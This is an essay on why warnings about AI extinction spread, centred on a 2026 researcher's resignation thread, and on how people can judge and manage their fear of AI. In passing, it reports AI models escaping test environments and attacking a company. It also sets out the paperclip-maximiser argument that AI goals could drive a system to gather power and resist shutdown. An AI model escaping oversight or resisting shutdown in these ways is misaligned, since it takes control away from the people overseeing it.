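Dan Sperber, the anthropologist who distinguished intuitive from reflective beliefs, objected that people seldom copy ideas. He imagined showing someone a meaningless scribble for a few seconds, asking them to draw it from memory, then showing their drawing to the next person, and so on. After ten people, the scribble would look quite different. But if the first drawing was a five-pointed star, the tenth would still be a star, because each person would recognise the shape and draw their own, ignoring any wobble in the one they saw. Dawkins thought such cases supported his view that ideas are copied, since people who copy the instruction "draw a star" don't copy one another's slips. Sperber answered that nobody had given them that instruction and that they had worked it out from what they already knew.

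Online warnings about AI spread both by exact copying and by retelling. With a repost button, a million people can pass on a sentence unchanged. But someone who explains that sentence to a friend has to rebuild the argument behind it, and may well turn it into something more familiar, like the plot of a film.

### Emotion and threat

In *Emotional Selection in Memes* (2001), Chip Heath, Chris Bell and Emily Sternberg tested whether emotion helps urban legends spread. They wrote several versions of each legend, some more disgusting than others. In the mildest version of one, a man notices a dead rat in his drink before tasting it, and in the strongest he swallows part of the rat. People were most willing to pass on the most disgusting versions. Legends with more disgusting elements also appeared on more urban-legend websites.

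In a 2012 study of nearly 7,000 New York Times articles, Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman found that readers were more likely to email articles that made people anxious, angry or awestruck, and less likely to email sad ones. Readers also shared positive articles more than negative ones overall, so a story about AI curing a disease should spread too.

People may also find warnings easier to believe than good news. Daniel Fessler, Anne Pisor and Carlos Navarrete (2014) found that Americans judged statements about hazards more credible than comparable statements about benefits, especially if they saw the world as a dangerous place. The researchers explain this by arguing that wrongly ignoring a warning usually does more harm than wrongly heeding it. For example, if eating a poisonous berry does 100 units of harm and avoiding a harmless one does 1 unit by wasting food, avoiding a berry is worthwhile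 whenever the probability that it is poisonous is above about 1%.

This reasoning supports reposting an AI warning more than obeying it. Reposting takes almost no effort, but halting AI development would be expensive if the danger isn't real, and a person who gives up a course or stops saving also makes a real sacrifice.

### Availability cascades

In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described how a claim can gain support through repetition. They called the process an availability cascade, after the availability heuristic, the habit of mind that Carroll used to explain his election results. It goes roughly like this:

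1. Somebody makes a vivid claim about a danger, often just after an accident or a scandal.
2. People who hear it can now easily call the danger to mind, so they think it likelier.
3. Others who know little about the subject see this concern and take it as evidence.
4. Some who have doubts keep them quiet, because doubting the danger would make them look callous or foolish.
5. Journalists and politicians respond to the concern they can see, so still more people hear the claim, and the process repeats from the second step.

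Kuran and Sunstein called people who deliberately start or steer such a cascade "availability entrepreneurs". One of their cases was Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State built beside a chemical dump, where they thought the evidence didn't justify the level of public alarm. But a cascade can amplify a true warning as readily as a false one, as Lichtenberg (2026) stresses in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*.

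A simple model of the third step shows why. Suppose people begin with even odds on whether a danger is real, and each finds one private clue that is right two times in three. They take turns saying whether they think the danger is real, and anyone left undecided goes by their own clue. If the first two say it is real, the odds are 2 × 2, or 4 to 1, in its favour. A third person whose clue suggests it isn't real halves the odds to 2 to 1, so she also says that it is. Everyone after her is in the same position, so even if a thousand people agree, their agreement is based on only two clues.

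If the danger is real, the chance that the first two clues both point to it is 4/9, and if it isn't, the chance is 1/9. This kind of run is therefore more likely to start when the warning is true. But once a run has started, it is equally likely to continue whether or not the danger is real, so the thousandth person to repeat the warning adds no evidence beyond the first two clues.

Cascades can spread calm as well as alarm. In a 1995 book, Kuran argued that people often hide opinions they think are unpopular, so each underestimates how many others agree. When a few speak up, many more may quickly follow without having changed their minds. An outsider would find it hard to tell this sudden shift from a panic.

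### The resignation thread of September 2026

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had helped to train AI models at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. It was his first post there, according to Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. In seven short posts, Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence. He said the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

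Insiders had said similar things before. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024, he wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". That same week, Matt Shumer, the head of an AI start-up, published the essay *Something Big Is Happening*. He compared the moment to February 2020, when most people were ignoring the coming pandemic, and wrote that AI could already do the technical part of his job and would soon threaten other people's jobs.

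| Warning | Date | Views on X |
|---|---|---|
| Leike's resignation | May 2024 | 6.1 million |
| Sharma's resignation | February 2026 | About 1 million in 48 hours |
| Shumer's essay | February 2026 | Tens of millions within days |
| Coxon's resignation | September 2026 | Over 100 million within two days |

*I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) reports that Coxon's thread had 169 million views by 13 September, about 28 times as many as Leike's. The gap between Coxon and Sharma is less certain because Sharma's figure covers only two days. The blog post *The Poet Who Saw Mythos First* says fifteen million people saw a later thread in which someone asked Sharma how bad things were and he replied with a cartoon dog sitting calmly in a burning room. If that is right, far more people saw this thread than saw his letter in its first two days.

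Many reports treated the number of views as the number of people reached, but one person who sees a post several times can add several views. Fortune (2026) ran a report that the posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, though X had only about 125 million daily users on mobile devices in January, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's X is the AI community group chat* (2026). When the thread had 140 million views, Alberto counted just over 700,000 likes, or about one for every 200 views.

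### What other insiders said

Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied publicly that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic had no plan yet for making a superintelligence safe. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, also quotes Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks, who wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Another colleague, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". According to paddo, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Paul Christiano warned the same week about losing control of AI, and added that "most people could die". Chivers reports that Christiano joined the safety team of OpenAI's nonprofit.

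Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Hubinger's figure is close to AI researchers' median survey answer about losing control of AI, which was 10% in both 2022 and 2023. Hubinger's claim is much stronger, because he meant everybody's death within ten years, while the survey question set no deadline and also covered disempowerment.

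Coxon's sentence is weaker than it sounds, because someone who puts the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% both believe that AI "could" kill us all. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, accepts that many employees of the leading companies share Coxon's views, though he isn't sure they are a majority. He also says in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026) that people at these companies, Anthropic above all, work with a "religious energy" that distorts their forecasts.

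The views of Hubinger, Marks and Benton shouldn't be counted as three separate pieces of evidence, because the three work for the same company, have probably read the same arguments and talk to one another. But they see AI systems before the public does, so their agreement is still stronger evidence than that of three strangers reposting the same thread.

### Why this warning spread further than the others

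Lichtenberg considers the backing of current colleagues one of the real differences between this episode and earlier ones. That backing came early, with Hubinger replying about 83 minutes after Coxon's first post, according to the times encoded in their X post IDs. His reply could have helped the thread spread for nearly all the time it circulated, and it gave newspapers a percentage to print. But the reply may also have been partly a result of the thread's success, since Hubinger would have had less reason to answer a post that nobody was reading.

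Lichtenberg also suggests that hostility to data centres had made the public more receptive to such claims. By September, a Reuters/Ipsos survey found that 64% of respondents did not think building them rapidly was good, and 77% worried about higher electricity rates. Other polls found at least 71% opposed to a data centre in their own area. Someone who already dislikes AI companies for raising their bills may be quicker to share an accusation that those companies are reckless.

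However, the trackers he cites show opinion turning in February and March 2026. If a frightening text about AI needed that hostility to spread, Shumer's essay should have failed, because it came out just as the turn was beginning. The comparison isn't exact, because Shumer wrote mainly about jobs. It is better to compare his essay with Sharma's letter, since the public mood was the same for both. The essay had tens of millions of views, while the letter had about one million in its first two days.

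Sharma's letter and Shumer's text were written very differently. Tech Brew (2026) describes the letter as two pages with footnotes, about "interconnected crises" that went beyond AI, by a man who planned to study poetry. Shumer wrote for relatives and friends outside the industry and told them what might happen to their own work. Coxon wrote more plainly still and named the danger, which readers have to infer from Leike's sentence about shiny products, although Lichtenberg calls the two posts "nearly identical".

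Plain wording alone wasn't enough to make a warning spread. In 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of the leading AI companies, signed a one-sentence statement on the risk of extinction. Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google that year, put the odds of a catastrophe at 10% to 20%. Both warnings were blunt and came from far more eminent people than Coxon, but neither spread as his did.

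Coxon explained it as "basically a question of timing" in an interview quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. Over the summer, AI models had escaped from test environments, and OpenAI's models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to help "deliberately pace" development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Lambert compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, and thinks the events of 2026 dried the ground out.

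Two other warnings from that week give a rough check on how much timing mattered. Shortly before Coxon's resignation, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI. Slashdot's *AI Insiders Issue New Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI's vice-president of research, Aidan Clark, posted only hours before the thread that he was asking himself for the first time whether things were moving too fast. Both men were more senior than Coxon and spoke at about the same time, but Coxon got more attention. Neither of them had resigned, as Coxon had, and Clark had expressed a doubt rather than an accusation. Timing probably mattered a great deal, but mostly for a warning that was already simple and dramatic.

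Planning may also have helped. Coxon gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive interview before he posted. Lambert suspects that he also told AI safety groups in advance and asked them to spread the word, which Lambert calls normal practice. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) goes further and describes Coxon as sincere but part of an orchestrated media strategy. This would fit Kuran and Sunstein's concept of availability entrepreneurs. But campaigners had publicised many earlier warnings with far less effect, and Lambert thinks nobody involved, including Coxon, expected this result.

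Most commentators gave too little weight to chance. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published an experiment in which more than 14,000 people listened to unknown songs online and could download the ones they liked. The researchers divided most participants into eight groups and showed them how often others in their own group had downloaded each song. One song ranked first out of 48 in one group, 40th in another, and near the middle among listeners who saw no counts. The best songs seldom did badly and the worst seldom did well, but for the songs in between, small early differences in downloads grew into large ones.

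If September 2026 could be rerun eight times, a frightening warning from an insider might spread widely in most of the reruns, though it might not always be Coxon's. Nobody can measure how much each cause contributed to a single event. X could reduce this uncertainty by publishing hourly view counts for the thread and for Hubinger's reply, which would show whether views of the thread were already climbing steeply before he replied.

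Of these causes, only the colleagues' backing has much to do with whether the warning is true. If Ruth first learned in September that a leader of Anthropic's safety research puts the risk above 10%, that may be a good reason to raise her estimate above 1%. Seeing the statement forty times in a week gives her no further reason, though it will make the danger come to mind more easily.

### What people changed when they retold it

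Coxon's original thread was more hopeful than it would have seemed to most people who heard about it second-hand. He wrote that he was "optimistic about the potential for coordination" and that recent incidents had made it more feasible for American companies to agree to slow down. He reported what people in the industry believed without giving a probability of his own, but the headline of Forlini (2026), *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, presented their belief as his own claim.

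Hubinger's estimate changed too. He wrote "within the next decade", which runs to 2036, but paddo summarised it as over 10% "this decade", which ends about six years earlier. Presumably paddo had combined Coxon's deadline with Hubinger's number. Anyone who accepted the altered version would think Hubinger expected the same danger in less than half the time. Both changes are small reconstructions of the kind Sperber described, and each made the claim more frightening.

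### Fear as promotion

Lambert writes that "fear sells", meaning that people can't look away from it, but he doesn't accuse Coxon of bad faith. The journalist Taylor Lorenz was harsher, accusing Coxon of "vagueposting and fomenting fear" and asking for proof of specific negligence that somebody could correct. Ian Krietzberg of Puck News said Coxon had revealed nothing about either company that wasn't already public. Forlini mostly agrees with them, and thinks that without such details Coxon was more likely to cause anxiety than change.

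The demand for evidence is fair when applied to Coxon's claim that neither company "is acting responsibly". He later told Axios that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors, and that he was concerned about what it would do under pressure. The criticism is weaker against his statement about what AI developers believe, because Hubinger and Marks confirmed it under their own names. Forlini is also mistaken that Coxon offered the public nothing to act on, since the thread mentions a temporary ban on improving AI models.

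Other critics think the industry benefits from such warnings because investors are drawn to a product that sounds powerful enough to end the world. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, Anthropic at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan. Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that technology companies have spent years cultivating a myth of brilliant men whose creations nobody else can understand, and that because of this myth journalists now accept the builders' word on extinction. The linguist Emily Bender, whom he cites, similarly told KQED that people have used the phrase "artificial intelligence" to sell an idea ever since John McCarthy coined it in 1955.

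Coxon's main reply is that he left Anthropic after four months, and employees receive their shares only after six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he said in Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*. He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he could gain if AI companies in general rose in value. But he had just called for measures that would probably lower their value, and investors don't seem to have treated his warning as an advertisement. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, concedes that AI stocks fell in the days that followed. The political response would also have been poor publicity. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development.

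A subtler version of the charge is that large companies want regulation because small rivals can't afford to comply with it. That could explain why executives talk about danger, but it is a weak explanation for why an employee would resign and ask his colleagues to consider doing the same.

Newport, a computer scientist who finds the Anthropic posts "deranged", doesn't think profit explains them either. He thinks the danger comes from one narrow kind of system, an AI agent with hacking tools that runs for days without supervision, and that the companies could stop developing it with almost no loss of revenue. He guesses that they continue because they believe they are bringing about a superintelligence that will save or destroy the world. His criticism is severe, but he assumes that Hubinger is sincere.

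Lennard considers it a waste of time to ask whether executives are sincere. She argues that, whatever they believe, talk of extinction conveniently draws attention away from harms that AI already causes, including those from data centres and military uses. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that it distracts individual readers in this way, though they didn't study newspapers or legislatures. Still, opposition to data centres was strong in the same month that extinction was in the headlines.

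A warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from it. Companies that sell smoke alarms profit from fear of fire, but fire is a real danger. A profit motive is a reason to look for independent evidence, such as an outside report on how a model escaped from its test environment.

### "p(doom)" and the paperclip maximiser

People who discuss AI risk often ask one another for their "p(doom)", meaning the probability they assign to AI leading to catastrophe. The phrase is easy to pass on because it is short and faintly comic, and anyone can answer it with a number. The phrase leaves out what counts as doom, by what date, and whether the answer assumes that someone builds a superintelligence.

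Suppose a woman thinks there is a 50% chance that somebody builds the kind of AI these claims describe by 2040. If it is built, she gives a 20% chance that it takes power from humanity, and if that happens, a 50% chance that everyone dies. Asked for her p(doom), she could truthfully say 20% (a takeover, assuming the AI exists), 10% (a takeover by 2040) or 5% (extinction by that route). Two people who quote 5% and 20% might therefore have the same view of the risk. Lambert complains that people talk about existential risk while meaning very different things, and credits Hubinger with at least writing "kill all humans".

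The paperclip maximiser is a strange story used as shorthand for a longer argument about AI. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose highest goal is to make paperclips, and which turns first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories. The story illustrates the claims that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, including a silly one, and that almost any goal gives a machine reasons to gather resources and prevent people from switching it off.

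Many people have heard the paperclip story but don't know either of the claims behind it. The story also leaves out the steps that critics dispute most, such as why training would give a machine one overriding goal, how the machine would gain so much power, and why nobody would notice in time. A person who has heard only the short version may find it ridiculous or chilling, but can't yet assess the argument.

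The paperclip maximizer is an exception to the rule that emotion helps ideas spread. According to LessWrong's wiki, paperclips suited the example partly because people have no strong feelings about them. The idea was probably memorable because it was absurd. In 2017 it became a popular browser game in which the player acts as the AI.

According to the wiki, many readers misunderstood the example. They thought it was about a factory owner who carelessly orders a machine to make as many paperclips as possible. Yudkowsky has said that he meant a different failure, in which the makers ask for something sensible but training leaves the machine with a goal that nobody chose. Readers had apparently turned an unfamiliar idea into the old story of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom won't stop fetching water. The difference matters for preventing the disaster, because a more careful order,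 which would have saved the apprentice, wouldn't help with a machine that never took on the goal in the order.

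## Deciding whether a fear is proportionate, and what helps when it is not

A person who is afraid of AI can ask whether there is a danger to fear, whether the fear is stronger than that danger deserves, and whether being afraid does any good. The answers can differ. Ruth would say that there is a danger, but that the fear keeping her awake at night is stronger than it deserves and does no good.

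### Fear that fits but does no good

D'Arms and Jacobson (2000) used the term "moralistic fallacy" for the mistake of concluding that an emotion doesn't fit its object because it would be wrong to feel it. Yao retells two of their examples in *The good fit* (2023). Grief would harm a widowed parent's children, so the parent may have a duty not to grieve, but the death is still sad. It may also be wrong to laugh at a racist joke even when the joke is funny.

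People can easily let their view of how they ought to feel about AI change their estimate of the danger. A father who sees that his dread upsets his children may decide, perhaps rightly, that he ought to stop feeling it, but his decision doesn't make AI any safer. Conversely, a person who thinks it callous to stay calm when everyone might die may start to think that everyone probably will.

D'Arms and Jacobson accept that good people sometimes don't feel an emotion that would fit the situation. They think the brave warrior is unafraid in a battle that must not be lost, even though the situation really is fearsome. A review of their later book, *Rational Sentimentalism*, repeats the point that virtuous people will not fear everything worth fearing.

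Yao agrees that a duty not to feel something is no evidence about the feeling's object, but she thinks D'Arms and Jacobson accuse too many philosophers of the fallacy. In her view, feeling accurately is partly a moral achievement, because it requires caring about the right things. She might say that Owen, who minds a parking fine more than extinction, fails both to see how terrible extinction would be and to care enough about the people it would kill. That complaint is reasonable, though the research on scope insensitivity suggests that it applies to nearly everyone. But the complaint concerns how bad extinction would be, and caring about the right things doesn't help anyone judge whether the chance of it is 1% or 10%.

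### A comparison with the ordinary risk of dying

People can judge how strong their fear of AI should be by comparing it with a danger of similar size that they already live with. The US National Center for Health Statistics publishes life tables, which show how many of 100,000 newborns would be alive at each age if death rates stayed as they were in a given year. In recent tables, roughly 3% of those alive at 40 die before 50, nearer 4% for men and 2% for women.

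Suppose a 40-year-old also faces a separate chance *p* of being killed by AI within ten years. Their total chance of dying in that time is 1 − (1 − 0.03)(1 − *p*). The last column of the table gives the approximate age at which an American has the same ten-year chance of dying without any risk from AI.

| Chance of death from AI within ten years | Compared with the ordinary 3% | Total chance of death within ten years | Age with the same ordinary risk |
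|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | One third | 4.0% | Mid-forties |
| 5% | 1.7 times | 7.9% | Early fifties |
| 10% | 3.3 times | 12.7% | Close to 60 |

A 40-year-old who puts the risk from AI at 10% thinks he is about as likely to die in the next decade as someone close to 60. Few people close to 60 spend their nights terrified of dying before 70. If he spends his nights terrified, he is more afraid for himself than people usually are at those odds. But people close to 60 may fear death too little, since many avoid thinking about it. So the comparison can show him that his fear is unusual, but he still has to judge whether it is excessive.

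The comparison with a parent's own risk also leaves out children, who are much less likely to die. An eight-year-old American has about a 0.25% chance of dying before 18. A 1% chance of AI killing everyone in those ten years would be a third of a 40-year-old parent's ordinary risk but about four times the child's. Ruth pictures her children at night, so comparing the risk with her own mortality would make her fear seem more excessive than it is. But her 1% covers her whole lifetime. If a quarter of it falls within the next ten years, AI roughly doubles an eight-year-old's risk of dying over that period. Most parents manage to sleep despite the ordinary half of that risk, which comes from illness, accidents and violence.

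Ordinary deaths also mostly happen one at a time. If two children each have a 0.25% chance of dying, and the deaths are independent, the chance of losing both is about 1 in 160,000. The true figure is higher because families share cars and houses. But extinction would kill both children, so a 1% chance of extinction is a 1% chance of losing both.

A life table also leaves out the loss of everyone's future. Dying people can usually expect others to bring up their children and carry on their work. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler imagined people learning that they would live out their normal lives but the Earth would be destroyed thirty days after their deaths. He thought much of what they did, such as searching for a cure for cancer, would come to seem pointless. If he is right, extinction threatens something people value besides their own lives and their children's, and it is reasonable to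 fear it more than the table alone would justify.

It is easier to judge whether an action is proportionate than whether a feeling is. For example, a 1% chance of extinction would be no reason for Ruth to give up her course, because it lowers the course's expected value by at most 1%, even if extinction would make the course worthless. Someone who expects a 10% chance of extinction every decade has more reason to change plans whose benefits come late. At that rate, the chance that humanity survives the 27 years between saving money at 40 and using it at 67 is 0.9^2.7, or 75%. That might justify saving somewhat less, but not stopping.

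### How people who take the risk seriously think one should feel

In his 2007 essay *Feeling Rational*, Yudkowsky argued that reason does not require calm. He called an emotion irrational if it rests on mistaken beliefs, or on a way of thinking that tends to produce them. By this standard, calm needs justification as much as fear does. If a hot iron is approaching your face and you believe it is cool, your calm is irrational because it rests on a false belief.

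This standard works well for someone whose fear comes from a false belief. It is less useful to Ruth, who thinks there is a 1% chance that the iron is hot and wants to know how afraid to be. The economist Robin Hanson also objected in the comments that strong emotions can bias the beliefs they are supposed to follow.

*Feeling (instrumentally) Rational*, a reply to Yudkowsky, argues that only beliefs can be judged by their truth, and that emotions should be judged by whether they help. For example, sadness about a high chance of doom can make someone less productive at reducing it and tempt them to deceive themselves into a lower estimate. One commenter answered that wanting to avoid sadness is just as risky, because a person who won't face how high the chance is may work on the wrong things. Another thought the two essays disagreed only about what "rational" means. That seems right, since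 Yudkowsky asked whether an emotion fits the facts and his critic asked whether it is useful.

In 2008 Yudkowsky suggested "leaving a line of retreat" to stop fear from interfering with assessment. According to the summary in *[SEQ RERUN] Leave a Line of Retreat*, someone judging an unpleasant idea should picture what the world would be like if it were true, and what they would do then. Yudkowsky's own example was an employee who fears a layoff. Once she has worked out how long her savings would last and looked at the job market, she can more fairly estimate her chance of keeping the job.

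Yudkowsky added that picturing a feared world does no harm if that world isn't real. Carroll's election experiment counts against this, because people who imagined a result came to think it more likely. The method also fits extinction less well than the employee's layoff, because nobody can plan for life after extinction. But Ruth could still use it to prepare for a change in her estimate. If she concluded the chance was 10%, she might write more letters and give some money to a campaign, but she would still go to work on Monday. Knowing that could help her read the next serious report fairly.

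Nate Soares wrote in 2015 that many people have an internal "grim-o-meter" and feel they must match it to the state of the world. He thought this was hopeless, because a gauge with seven or perhaps twelve settings can't track the lives of billions of people. It would either stay at its maximum or swing with events that have little bearing on a person's daily life. He suggested letting it respond to the work at hand instead. A person can then be grim when the work is hard and enjoy a picnic afterwards, without believing that the world is any safer.

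Soares's advice suits people who have already arranged their work around the risk, since they lose little by being cheerful. It is riskier for someone who accepts the danger but has done nothing about it, because a period of alarm might prompt them to act.

Yudkowsky, in *Eliezer's Unteachable Methods of Sanity* (December 2025), described how he copes. When journalists ask, he tells them he has "a great distaste for drama" and remembers that the end of the world isn't about him. He also simply decides to stay sane, partly by not expecting himself to fall apart. He thinks some people behave wildly in a crisis only because they believe that is normal. He doubted that others could copy his methods, and allowed that medication may work better than clear thinking when the brain makes too little of some chemical. Raymond Arnold, who had asked him to write the essay, said it had helped him to hear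 that he could just choose not to be melodramatic.

A commenter objected that avoiding crazy behaviour isn't enough. Someone whose life had meaning because the world would go on after them may no longer know what a sane response would be. Scheffler's thought experiment suggests that many people would be in this position.

### Dread that may have another cause

In late 2022, a LessWrong writer known as Valentine, who had been through such dread himself and become severely depressed, argued that the terror many readers felt came from distress in the body rather than from AI. He thought this distress often had much older causes, and that thinking about the apocalypse distracted readers from it, much as alcohol distracts a drinker. By his test, if your heart is racing over something that nothing you do in the next few minutes can affect, you are not seeing your situation accurately, because the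 body's emergency reactions prepare you to act within minutes. He advised readers, before trying to work on AI, to pay attention to the physical feeling without the story attached to it. He stressed that he was not denying that the risk was real.

Some readers recognised themselves in the essay, and one wished they had read it four years earlier, when they were in serious trouble. Others had never felt this way but still thought AI likely to wipe out humanity. Several complained that Valentine applied to everyone a description that fit only some people, and one said he treated disagreement as a symptom of the addiction, so no objection could count against him. Another pointed out that people have always done good work while still frightened, and that processing one's past can become an endless task too.

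One reader tested Valentine's rule by imagining a locked room. You will die of thirst in a few days unless you find the five-digit code that opens the door, and trying all 100,000 codes at one per second takes nearly 28 hours. Your life is in danger, although no particular minute matters. Another reader answered that a pounding heart still wouldn't help you enter the codes. Both were right. You can use the rule to recognize alarm that isn't useful, but not to rule out danger.

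A sceptic could easily misuse Valentine's theory to dismiss the belief along with the dread. Suppose you put the risk at 5%, and an anxious colleague tells you it is 30%. You then learn that he would have said so whatever the evidence. By Bayes' rule, his warning should make no difference, so your estimate should return to 5% but not drop below it. C. S. Lewis mocked this kind of dismissal in the 1940s, complaining that people explain why an opponent came to hold a silly opinion without first showing that it is silly.

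Calm has psychological causes too. Someone may find the reassuring arguments convincing because they own shares in an AI company, are fond of their chatbot, or can't bear to think about their children dying. If explaining people's worry were a fair reason to dismiss them, we could dismiss calm people the same way, and we would learn nothing about AI from either explanation.

People can check whether Valentine's theory fits them. If their dread shifts to a war or a pandemic whenever AI is out of the news, AI probably isn't its main cause. If their dread rises and falls with serious news about AI, an anxious temperament explains less of it. Neither result should change their estimate of the risk from AI.

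### What clinicians advise and what researchers have tested

No published trial appears to have tested a treatment for fear of extinction by AI, so the best evidence comes from similar fears. Even diagnosis is difficult, because the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual describes the worry in generalised anxiety disorder as out of proportion to the actual likelihood or impact of the feared event. To apply this to AI, a therapist would need an opinion on how likely extinction is, and one who thinks the idea absurd will see illness in a worry that another therapist finds reasonable. It is safer to ask clients how much fear they themselves think is warranted, and what the fear prevents them from doing.

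The same difficulty affects a common exercise in cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to examine and change unhelpful patterns of thought and behaviour. A client who fears that a friend no longer likes her lists the evidence for and against, and often feels better because the thought turns out to be exaggerated. In *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (Rodriguez, 2026), a podcast episode from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, Greenberg, the founder of Clearer Thinking, calls this exercise "actually really unhelpful" for people who have already studied AI risk at length and concluded that it is serious.

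He suggests imagining a magic dial that controls how much fear you feel. Rodriguez was drawn to the idea that constant fear was the correct response to the truth. But when he asked where she would set the dial, she said she would turn it far down, though not to zero. The question helped because it let her keep her view of the danger while admitting that so much fear wasn't useful. Some clients resist therapy because they think the therapist wants to remove their fear completely, and the dial lets them choose to keep some of it.

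CBT also has methods that don't involve disputing the danger. In 1983 Thomas Borkovec and colleagues had students who worried a great deal save their worries for a fixed half-hour each day. After four weeks, they spent less of the day worrying than untreated students. Ruth could try this without changing her estimate. At three in the morning, she could tell herself that she will think about AI at six that evening, when she can also think more clearly.

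Treatment for chronic worry generally works. In 2014 Pim Cuijpers and colleagues combined 41 studies of psychological treatment for generalised anxiety disorder and found an average benefit of 0.84 standard deviations, which is large. Most comparisons were with people on waiting lists, though, which tends to make a treatment look better than a comparison with another treatment would.

A smaller trial suggests that focusing on the worrying itself may help. Hans Nordahl and colleagues reported in 2018 on 60 patients who received either standard CBT or metacognitive therapy, which deals with people's beliefs about worry, such as that they can't stop or that worrying keeps them safe. After treatment, 65% of the metacognitive group had recovered, compared with 38% of the CBT group. Someone might believe, for example, that relaxing about AI would leave their children unprotected. A therapist can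 question that belief without mentioning the probability of extinction.

Acceptance and commitment therapy (ACT) teaches people to let unpleasant thoughts and feelings come without fighting them, and to act on what they value anyway. Edgington and Nelson (2026), in *AI and Existential Dread*, recommend it for teenagers, along with narrative therapy, in which clients retell the story of their lives. They report no trial of either therapy, and they focus mainly on teenagers who feel inferior to AI or see no point in learning skills. They also suggest teaching teenagers that AI has limitations and isn't conscious. That might reassure a young artist who feels replaceable, but not someone who fears extinction, because an AI wouldn't need to be conscious to kill people.

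ACT has done about as well as CBT for anxiety in general, for instance in a 2012 trial by Joanna Arch and colleagues with 128 patients with various anxiety disorders. Greenberg uses "acceptance" to mean that a person stops mentally rebelling against the facts so that they can act, though some people take the word to mean giving up. A patient with a probably fatal illness, for example, can accept the odds and still do everything possible to improve them.

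Cancer survivors' fear that the disease will return is probably closer to Ruth's fear than ordinary worry is. The danger is real and uncertain, and patients can do only a little about it. In 2017 Phyllis Butow and colleagues published a trial in which 222 Australian survivors received either relaxation training or a five-session treatment that drew on ACT and metacognitive therapy. The second treatment reduced fear more, and the difference remained six months later. The therapists did not need to convince anyone that the cancer was gone for good. This is encouraging for people who fear AI, although doctors can check a survivor for cancer and no similar test exists for what Ruth fears.

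Climate change is closer to AI in that it threatens everyone and people disagree about how bad it will be. A Swedish pilot trial published in 2023 gave 60 people distressed about the climate either eight weeks of online CBT or a place on a waiting list, and the treated group became less distressed. A trial of this size can't show how long the benefit lasts or which part of the treatment produced it. But researchers could repeat it at little cost with people distressed about AI. They could also ask participants how likely they think a scenario is and how much they fear it, which a study of readers would need to ask anyway.

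Clinicians also advise people to limit how much news they read. Greenberg says that people often open social media to relax but end up more alert, having replaced one worry with another. He recommends replacing social media with something restful that they will be glad to have done, such as taking a walk or calling a friend. He thinks replacing it with useful work fails because they still need the rest.

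In an experiment, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to deactivate their Facebook accounts for four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections. Their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, while their knowledge of the news fell by about 0.19. The gain was small, although people who mostly read alarming posts might benefit more. The loss matters for AI because some news should change a person's estimate of the risk, but Ruth could get most of what she needs from one careful article a month.

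Many people say that taking action helps. Rodriguez reports that some people who work on existential risk and similar problems became less anxious once they began doing something concrete. In a 2022 study of 284 students by Sarah Schwartz and colleagues, those whose climate anxiety interfered with their lives tended to have more symptoms of depression, but this link was much weaker among those who took part in collective action. Individual action, such as recycling, made no clear difference. The study surveyed the students only once, so less depressed people may find it easier to take part in collective action.

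Taking action does not reliably relieve the fear. In the survey that Greenberg's team ran for the episode, all the respondents worked on such problems, yet 54% reported anxiety or worry connected with their work and 68% had trouble switching off from it. People who take up a cause to feel better may start to see every free evening as a failure. It makes more sense for Ruth to write to her representative because she thinks the risk deserves it, and to treat any relief as a bonus.

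Someone who hasn't slept properly for weeks, can't work or is thinking about suicide needs professional help soon, whatever the true risk from AI. For obsessive fears like those of Gerard's correspondents, therapists commonly use exposure and response prevention, in which the client deliberately faces the frightening thought and then refrains from checking, arguing or asking for reassurance. Sending such a person another refutation of the basilisk might do harm, because they get brief relief from each one and learn to look for the next.

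Owen has the opposite problem, and clinicians have little to offer him, since people rarely seek treatment for feeling too calm. He could try Greenberg's dial and decide he wants to be somewhat more alarmed. But he can do what he thinks a 30% chance requires without being frightened. For example, he can set up a monthly donation in five minutes, and the bank will pay it however he feels.

### The objection that therapy makes a political problem private

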